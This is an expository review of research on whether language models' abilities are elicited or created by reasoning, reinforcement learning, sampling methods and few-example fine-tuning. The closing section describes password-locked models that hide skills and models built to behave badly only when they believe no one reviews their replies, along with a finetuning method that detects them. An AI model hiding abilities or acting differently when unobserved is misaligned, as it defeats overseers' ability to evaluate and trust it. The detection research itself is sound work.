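A model cannot derive an isolated fact, such as the name of somebody's spouse, from unrelated facts, so if it reliably gives the right name after reasoning, the name must have been in its weights. But the model may need several rounds of computation to retrieve it. The filler experiment supports this view, since "Let me think." contains no information about anyone's marriage.

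Recall is harder to distinguish from inference when other facts narrow down the answer. Calderon and colleagues give the example of where the band Oasis played its first show. A model might have stored the answer, the Boardwalk club, or it might guess it from the stored facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. A correct guess would not show that the model had stored where the first show took place. The list of Nepalese kings is also ambiguous, because the first nine names make it easier to work out the next king.

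The best evidence for retrieval is therefore the improvement on questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. The weights stayed the same, and neither filler nor facts from the model's own reasoning added outside knowledge. This improvement fits the definition of elicitation much better than a gain from further training does. For instance, when Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its reasoning did not look consistently better, and it often just reached the right answer sooner.

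### What would carry over to base models

The models in Calderon and colleagues' study and in *Thinking to Recall* are all post-trained, so neither paper has figures for a base model. The high encoding rates probably carry over to base models, because models learn most of their facts during pretraining. Continuing a Wikipedia page may even suit a base model better than a post-trained one. Calderon and colleagues added the question-based task partly because post-trained models often continue a text without stating the fact.

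There is direct evidence that base models' recall of a fact depends on how they learned it. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks received post-training only on questions and answers, and Berglund and colleagues found that base models recalled facts better in one direction than in the other. The size of the gap on ordinary facts is harder to predict. A fair test would need a few examples in the prompt, so that problems with the question format were not counted as failures of recall.

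The benefit of reasoning is less likely to carry over to base models in full. Gekhman and colleagues recount that early studies found no gain from filler text, and that later researchers had to train models specifically to use it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the Gemma3 models had no special training in reasoning and thought step by step only because the prompt told them to. Doing so made the three larger models more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight, but less consistent. A base model has had no such training either, so it may respond similarly.

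Related facts in the prompt should help a base model more reliably, because pretraining teaches it to predict text from context. The biographies are an extreme case, since the network could produce the employer only after reading the earlier details. One could test this on ordinary facts by giving a base model the true statements from another model's reasoning and comparing its answers with those it gives after filler of the same length. False statements would probably mislead it too.

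## How much reasoning skill is already in the base model

Models that reason before they answer recall more facts and solve harder mathematics problems than models that answer immediately. Most of these reasoning models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what this training adds. If it mainly makes a base model use skills it already had, base models can reason much better than they usually do.

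### Learning from checkable answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. GRPO, the standard version, weights each solution by its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε).

Here rᵢ is 1 if solution i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

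Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems contribute least to reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a correct solution in fewer than 1% of its groups of eight attempts. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to strengthen solutions that the base model already finds. It isn't conclusive, because practice on easier problems changes the weights, which might let the model solve a problem that the base model could not.

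### Base models catch up over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues tested how much reasoning skill base models already have in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions whose only post-training was reinforcement learning. The prompts contained no worked examples.

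With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Another trained model led its base model by nearly 30% with one attempt but fell behind with more.

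Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 60% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average accuracy with one attempt per problem has risen from 5% to 36%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model will solve only six. This can happen because making one approach more probable makes others less probable, including rare ones that work on different problems.

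Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find correct solutions more often without giving it new ways to reason. They also found that the base models assigned fairly high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. By contrast, models trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved problems their base models could not.

### Lucky guesses and answer keys

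A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem can also get the right answer by guessing. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which much of this research uses, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, meaning those a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 hard problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, and 23 had at least one. On AIME 2024, they found valid reasoning for five of six hard problems the base model solved, after setting aside one unclear case, and for four of six that the trained model solved.

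These checks suggest that guessing raises both models' scores by similar amounts, but six AIME problems is a very small sample, and one problem is worth more than three percentage points on a 30-problem exam. Programming is a better test because a wrong program rarely passes all its checks by luck. The trained programming models also lost their lead over many attempts, but they started from models that were already post-trained, so this result is about reinforcement learning, not base models. Cai and colleagues report that other researchers who graded the reasoning as well as the answers reached a more favourable view of what reinforcement learning adds.

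In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern when they compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained with GRPO alone. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the trained model led by 8.6 percentage points with 64 attempts and by 4.6 with 128. With 256 attempts, both scored about 61%. The base model may have caught up partly by guessing. The researchers graded only final answers, and in 16 attempts the base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

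A high pass@k score also doesn't show that the model could pick out the right answer itself, because someone has to know the answer to find it among 256 attempts. Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer, needs no answer key. In Zhang and colleagues' data, at least one of 16 attempts by the base model was correct for 30.0% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 16.7%.

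Even so, 16.7% is well above the base model's average of 10.0% for a single attempt, and not far below the trained model's 19.3%. Voting therefore recovers much of the gain from training, though it takes sixteen times as many attempts. Voting also helps the trained model, whose most common answer was correct for 25.8% of the problems.

### Sampling whole solutions by their probability

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) look for a better way to use the base model's own judgement. Their method, power sampling, tries to draw whole solutions in proportion to a power of their probability:

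p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where x is a complete text and the sum runs over all possible texts. With α at 4, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

This may sound like sampling at a low temperature, but a low temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, without regard to what could follow. Suppose a model writes only two tokens. It writes "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. With α at 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, the two methods give different results:

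| Text | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 55% | 38% |
| ba | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| bb | 28% | 22% | 31% |

Low-temperature sampling starts with "b" 62% of the time, because "b" is the more probable first token. Sampling from the power distribution starts with "a" 55% of the time, because the most probable complete text begins with "a". In a mathematics problem, "b" might be a tempting first step that leads to many muddled solutions, while "a" leads to one clear solution.

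Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the difference. For any two next tokens a and b, the odds of a over b under the power distribution equal the low-temperature odds multiplied by

exp[(α − 1)(H_b − H_a)].

H_a and H_b are Rényi entropies, which measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the texts that could follow each token. In the example, "a" has one continuation, so H_a is 0, and "b" has two equally likely continuations, so H_b is ln 2. The factor is 2, which raises the odds of "a" from 0.62 to 1.23. A method that uses only the next token's probabilities cannot calculate this factor.

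Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeatedly rewriting a draft. In their main experiments, α is 4 and the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Choose a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. Write a new version from that position to the end of the current block.
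4. Accept the new version or keep the old one, using the rule below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then move on to the next block.

The probability of accepting a new version x′ in place of the old version x is

min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}.

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The rewriting method proposes some texts more often than others, and the two q terms correct for this. If they are equal, a version twice as probable as the current text always replaces it, and a version half as probable replaces it one time in 16. With enough repetitions, this procedure (the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm) would sample exactly from the power distribution. For solutions of average length, ten repetitions per block already require nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

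### The gains on four tests

Karan and Du compared power sampling with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and GRPO. They tested two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the post-trained Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which they also call a base model. The table gives the percentage correct on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming tasks) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions). AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often another language model rates the answer above a standard one.

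| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
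| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

MATH500 is the most useful comparison with reinforcement learning because the GRPO models were trained on the same kind of problem. Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on this benchmark for both Qwen models, without additional training or access to correct answers. It also kept the base model's variety of outputs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it beat GRPO whenever the models had more than one attempt, and it matched the base model's score over many attempts.

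Much of the improvement comes from low temperature alone. On the first three tests, it accounts for about 60% to 80% of the two Qwen models' gains from power sampling. Phi has the largest gain in the table, 51.9 points on HumanEval, and 37.2 of those points come from low temperature. Power sampling's lead over GRPO for Phi on that test is also misleading, because GRPO training on mathematics had made the model worse at programming.

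Most of the benefit of power sampling seems to come from a few points in a solution. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that rewrites drafts mainly near tokens where the model is uncertain and leaves alone the long stretches where the next token is almost certain. On HumanEval, more than half of all blocks contained no token uncertain enough to revisit. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version was up to 12.6 times faster than original power sampling and at least as accurate on all three tests.

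### When a probable solution is a correct one

Sharpening a model's probabilities can only help if probable solutions tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato express this as a covariance. If r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, average accuracy changes with α at the rate

d E[r] / dα = Cov(r, log p(x)),

with both sides calculated under the current power distribution. A positive covariance means that the more probable solutions are more often correct, so a higher α improves accuracy. With a popular mistake, as in the example of the two kinds of author, the covariance is negative and accuracy falls. The large gains on MATH500 are therefore evidence that the base models' probabilities contain information about which solutions are correct.

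Tomihari and Sato also show that reinforcement learning would produce the power distribution if the reward were the model's own log-probability for its answer and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Such training uses no information about which answers are right. If real reinforcement learning did nothing more, power sampling should reproduce its gains.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether power sampling works for the reason Karan and Du give. They find that practical versions do not get close to the power distribution. With α at 4, nearly every change the rewriting procedure accepts makes the text more probable, so the procedure acts as a search for probable text. A faster version, which develops many partial solutions at once and copies the promising ones, ends up with a few nearly identical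 solutions.

A much simpler search worked about as well as power sampling. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 solutions at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With this search, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% with low-temperature sampling and 70.6% with the faster version of power sampling. On GPQA, choosing the most probable of several complete solutions did slightly better than the faster version for all three models they tested.

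Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution to see what the distribution itself would achieve. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat low-temperature sampling by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.9 on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. They conclude that matching the power distribution improves on low-temperature sampling only when a model is already reasonably well suited to the task.

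The collapse happens because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. A 600-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability below 10⁻²⁷. A bare guess with a probability of one in a million is more than 10²¹ times as probable, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to more than 10⁸⁴. An imperfect sampler avoids the collapse because it never finds the shortest texts.

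Their criticism changes the explanation of power sampling more than the evidence about base models. Picking the most probable of several solutions also uses only the base model's own probabilities. With either method, a base model that averages 39% on ordinary samples can reach about 70%.

### Harder problems

The gains disappear on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling with two base models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

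| Base model and exam | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling did not meaningfully beat greedy decoding, which uses far less compute, in any of the four cases. A version of power sampling that rewrote only at likely decision points scored 9.8% on all 120 problems with the 4B model, about the same as ordinary sampling. Each exam has only 30 problems and the greedy figures come from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little. But reinforcement learning beat power sampling in every row, by about 6 to 14 points.

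One problem was that power sampling made the 4B model less likely to finish its solutions. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a search for probable text can get stuck in it.

Zhang and colleagues found that sharpening gained only 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling on MATH-500, much less than in Karan and Du's table. This is probably mainly because Zhang and colleagues drew their ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.6, which already gives some of the benefit of sharpening, while Karan and Du used a temperature of 1. Reinforcement learning gained about 13 points there for all three of Zhang and colleagues' base models. Sharpening therefore accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of reinforcement learning's gain on MATH-500, and for practically none of its gain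 on AIME.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

To find out where the rest of the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues combined the 4B base model with its trained version. At every position they compared the token each model ranked highest. If the two agreed, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they disagreed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. They then measured how much of the training gain an intervention recovered:

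recovery = (accuracy with intervention − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy).

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the method recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

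Every combined solution began with "Alright", because the trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain. A single word used for every problem can't contain any mathematics, so this is strong evidence of elicitation. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the opening came from the model's training data. The word may therefore lead the model to predict a more thorough solution, much like the careful citation in the example of the two kinds of author.

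The 35% figure is imprecise, however. Forcing the nearly identical opening "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.6%, or 17% of the gain. The base model's accuracy on these problems varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

The trained model's token choices after "Alright" contributed more, raising accuracy by another 5.2 points. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's top-ranked token at the same positions, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. So most of the gain came from the trained model's choices, and much less from replacing a random choice with a fixed one.

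Those choices are hard to imitate with simple rules. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write it after certain formulas reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. A looser rule inserted the word whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model often stops to check its work when there is something to check, such as whether it has counted a case twice, while a fixed rule also interrupts reasoning that was going well.

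### What a 4% change can contain

The tokens on which the models agree include many that almost any competent model would write, such as the rest of a formula or the end of a common phrase. The 96% agreement is therefore a poor measure of how much of the reasoning skill is already in the base model.

The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% of tokens that the trained model chose comes to about 250 per solution. That many well-placed words are enough to explain the solution to many competition problems. The trained model chose them after reading the problem and the work so far, so they can contain mathematical decisions, which a word like "Alright" cannot.

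Most of the borrowed tokens look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% of the replacements changed ordinary content words, often just the phrasing, and 12% changed the formatting of formulas. Only 2% changed numbers, but some of those corrected a value that broke a condition in the problem. An early change can alter everything the base model writes afterwards. The combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, which averaged 3,248 tokens.

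Base models give high probability to trained models' solutions, but because so few tokens differ, this is weak evidence that the base models could have found those solutions. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.1 to 4% of the tokens in a solution and 0.95 to the rest. The perplexity is about 1.15, so the solution looks highly predictable, but the base model would rarely make all the decisive choices itself. A more informative test would measure the probability the base model gives to a correct step at the few positions where the solution could go wrong.

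The combination also solved more problems than either model alone when each had many attempts. The table gives the percentage of the 120 AIME problems that each solved at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, combined | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
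| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, combined | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

For the 4B model at 256 attempts, the combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Using the trained model for 92% of whole solutions and the base model for the rest gave no such advantage (61.5%). Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the model useful choices but also made its solutions less varied. Comparing only the base and trained models can't separate these effects, so a trained model that solves no more problems than its base model may still have learned something.

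### Evidence that training can add ability

Researchers often call the set of problems a model can solve its capability boundary, and ask whether training moves it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define the boundary as the problems a model would solve at least sometimes with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition includes every problem whose answer can be written down, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. A useful definition needs a limit on the number of attempts, and whether training moves the boundary can depend on that limit.

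According to Tomihari and Sato, Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that models given prolonged reinforcement learning could outperform their base models even over many attempts. Most comparisons that found that training only sharpens what the base model can already do used smaller open models, and their results may not hold for longer training.

Cai and colleagues supplemented reinforcement learning with a few solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved only after more than 32 attempts or failed to solve in 256. They trained the model on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, then continued with ordinary GRPO. Across five starting models, most of them already post-trained, the share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests that models can move past their earlier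 limit when they are shown a few solutions they would not have found, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning does this unaided.

Agents, which use tools over many steps, provide a different kind of evidence. Zhai and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and trained it further to answer questions with a search tool. They measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use the tool up to T times. T matters because some questions require a search that depends on the result of an earlier one. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director requires first finding out who directed the film.

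On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that it had solved. With a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse (33.5%, against 36.3% for the starting model). It pulled ahead only with more attempts, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Training on expert demonstrations for the same practice questions reduced the number solved to 73.

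A gain of five and a loss of one could easily be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three. But the researchers found the same five-to-one split on another 100 questions, which needed two independent searches. Together, the two five-to-one results make ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the expansion is probably real but small.

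Zhai and colleagues' explanation is closer to sharpening than their headline suggests. The trained model did not benefit from longer chains of searches than the starting model did. They conclude that training shifted probability towards strategies the starting model already had, especially those that led it to use the retrieved information well.

The gains in *KARL* (2026) are larger. Researchers at the software company Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, a post-trained model, to search document collections. They trained one version to write biomedical reports and scored each report by how many required facts it contained. After three rounds of training, its average score with one attempt matched the starting model's best of eight attempts, and its best of two exceeded the starting model's best of 16.

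However, *KARL* tested only up to 16 attempts, and a higher limit might have changed its result. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics results, the trained 4B model was still 8 points ahead at 16 attempts and lost its lead only at 256.

For another version, the Databricks researchers tracked results on individual practice questions. They left the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts out of the training, and the trained model still solved 37.2% of them at least once. This is good evidence that practice on some questions can help with others, but weaker evidence that the starting model could not solve the questions it failed. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, and would then solve it at least once in another 16 attempts 56% of the time. Running the starting model again would show how many questions move between the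 failed and solved groups by chance.

In a further experiment, much of the improvement came from one skill, which was summarising what the model had found so far when a search became too long. The starting model scored 0.44 on a difficult search test when it did everything itself. The score rose to 0.54 when the trained model did only the summarising, and to 0.46 when it did only the searching. The fully trained system scored 0.57. As with the borrowed tokens, better choices at certain points improved the result while the starting model did the rest of the work.

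Long tasks may show expansion more often because improvements on each step multiply. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task about six times in a million, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success on each step to 80%, it completes the task about one time in nine. The model could already do every step, so testing the steps separately would show only greater reliability, even though the model can now complete a whole task that it practically never completed before.

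## Whether fine-tuning on a few examples brings knowledge out or puts it in

If a base model improves sharply at a task after training on a few examples, the natural explanation is that it already had the ability, since a few examples seem too little to teach it. This explanation is stronger when the examples contain much less information than the ability requires.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

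*LIMA* (2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

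These examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) recount in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Lin and colleagues later got similar behaviour from a base model with a carefully designed prompt and no change to its weights.

A thousand examples can't contain all the history, medicine and cookery that an assistant draws on, so these results are strong evidence that its facts come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that its skills do. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that simple methods work to some degree, without measuring how much they leave out. It counts knowledge as superficial if a model can show it after only the output layer is trained, and by this standard mathematical reasoning needs more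 than superficial knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the first few examples.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that worked examples, if they are good enough, can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, so training on them isn't always elicitation.

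### Making "very little" precise

One way to measure the amount of training is to count the parameters it changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trains a small random selection of a model's parameters and compares the result with the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between those two, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. As the number of trained parameters increased, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

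At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text, which is far too little for a large body of facts. But the 50% is a best case, and part of a gap like this may exist only because the model answered in the wrong format.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measure that also covers prompts and training data. They define the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ and for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score with the model's help:

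C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. Its length doesn't include standard software libraries or the model itself. The researchers also use the model to compress the prompts and examples, so a token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the probability is 1 in 1,024. A predictable prompt therefore adds very little to the program's length.

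Without any adaptation, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones did little better. On translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

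The same methods got the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model to 67.6% on GSM8K but never got an untrained copy above 1.1%, so pretraining supplied most of what the model needed. The pretrained model's best score still required about 5 million bits (roughly 625 kilobytes). SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, roughly the size of the whole model. A few hundred bytes are enough to bring out good performance in some of these models, but the best performance can take far more.

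After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes knowledge from pretraining easier to reach. But the post-training data included the training data for both tests in this comparison, so some of the effect may be ordinary learning.

A short program is evidence of knowledge in the model only if the task would need a long program without it. Reversing the letters of a word takes a few dozen bytes of Python and no language model at all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the information a model contains about a task as the difference

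I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

where C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that works without the model. Nobody knows how to measure this first term for realistic tasks. For word problems in English it must be large, since no one expects 545 bytes of code to read English and do the arithmetic. For simpler skills the comparison is much less clear.

### What a hundred labels can carry

Suppose a model answers 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions at chance. A researcher trains it on 100 other questions with their answers, and its accuracy on the 10,000 rises to 80%. If yes and no are equally likely and no answer helps with any other, getting a share a of N answers right requires at least

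N × [1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)]

bits of information about them. For 10,000 questions and 80% accuracy, this is about 2,780 bits.

The 100 training labels carry at most 100 bits. Even if someone who knew all 10,000 answers chose those bits to be as helpful as possible, they could raise accuracy only to about 56%. Nearly all the information must therefore have been in the model before the training. (The text of the training questions could also carry information, so the researcher has to check that it doesn't give away any test answers.)

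The argument fails when the answers follow a rule. Suppose every test question asks whether a word belongs to the same category, and that category is one of 1,024 that the model could learn to apply. Ten well-chosen labels, each ruling out half of the remaining categories, identify the right one. The model can then answer all 10,000 questions correctly, because the answers together contain only ten bits of information. A hundred labels could in principle pick out one rule from about 10³⁰, so they could be enough to specify a procedure that the model has never carried out.

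Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that a single label can remove even more uncertainty than this. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicts a yes for some word, then a yes identifies the rule and removes ten bits. But the learner should expect a yes only once in 1,024 cases, and a no removes almost nothing, so such a label removes only about 0.01 bits on average. No yes-or-no label can remove more than one bit on average, so the limit of 100 bits for 100 labels still holds on average.

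Donoway and colleagues suggest that a few examples often work because they show a pretrained model which of its existing skills to use. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4" or "A simple addition problem", and one example shows it which kind of answer the user wants. This is a clear case of elicitation. Fine-tuning is harder to classify when the model knows every part of a procedure but has never combined them, because the examples contain little information, yet the model may be doing something new.

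### Counting the information a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data that carries over to new questions. They call it excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test.

The sum is the total log loss on the n training labels, with the loss on each label measured just before the model trains on that label. L_test is the average loss on new examples after training. If the model learns quickly, only the first few labels have high loss.

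Suppose a model starts by guessing, at a loss of 1 bit per label. After 10 examples the loss falls to 0.1 bits and stays there. Over 100 examples the sum is 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.1 = 19 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits leaves an EDL of 9 bits. Suppose another model needs 500 examples before its loss falls to 0.1, and trains on 1,000. Its sum is 550 bits and its EDL is 450. Both models end with the same loss, but the second took in fifty times as much information. If the labels are random, the loss on new examples never falls and the EDL is zero, however well the model memorises its training data.

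*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments that varied whether models already had relevant knowledge linked the difference in information needed to that knowledge.

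The controlled experiments matter because EDL can be low either when the model already had a skill or when it learned a simple new rule. Pretraining can make a rule easy to learn without teaching it, so that learning it takes few bits. EDL also depends on the training method, so changing the learning rate can change its value for the same model and data. If the score covers the whole response, learning a format such as "The answer is X" looks like rapid learning early in training. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

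### Models known to have the ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that when researchers train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations is often enough to bring the skill back. How informative this recovery is depends partly on how quickly a model without the skill would learn it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made this comparison for behavioural tendencies rather than knowledge. They made five pairs of models from the post-trained Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair behaved badly, for instance by failing to mention an obvious danger, but only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its replies. The other never behaved badly. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt did not distinguish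 the two models in each pair.

The researchers then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, updating 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it more strongly than its partner. Across their experiments, updating between 3% and 25% of the trainable parameters worked best. When they updated far fewer, neither kind of model learned anything, and when they updated all of them, both kinds learned the behaviour. A large gain from full fine-tuning would therefore have been weak evidence of which model had the behaviour to begin with.

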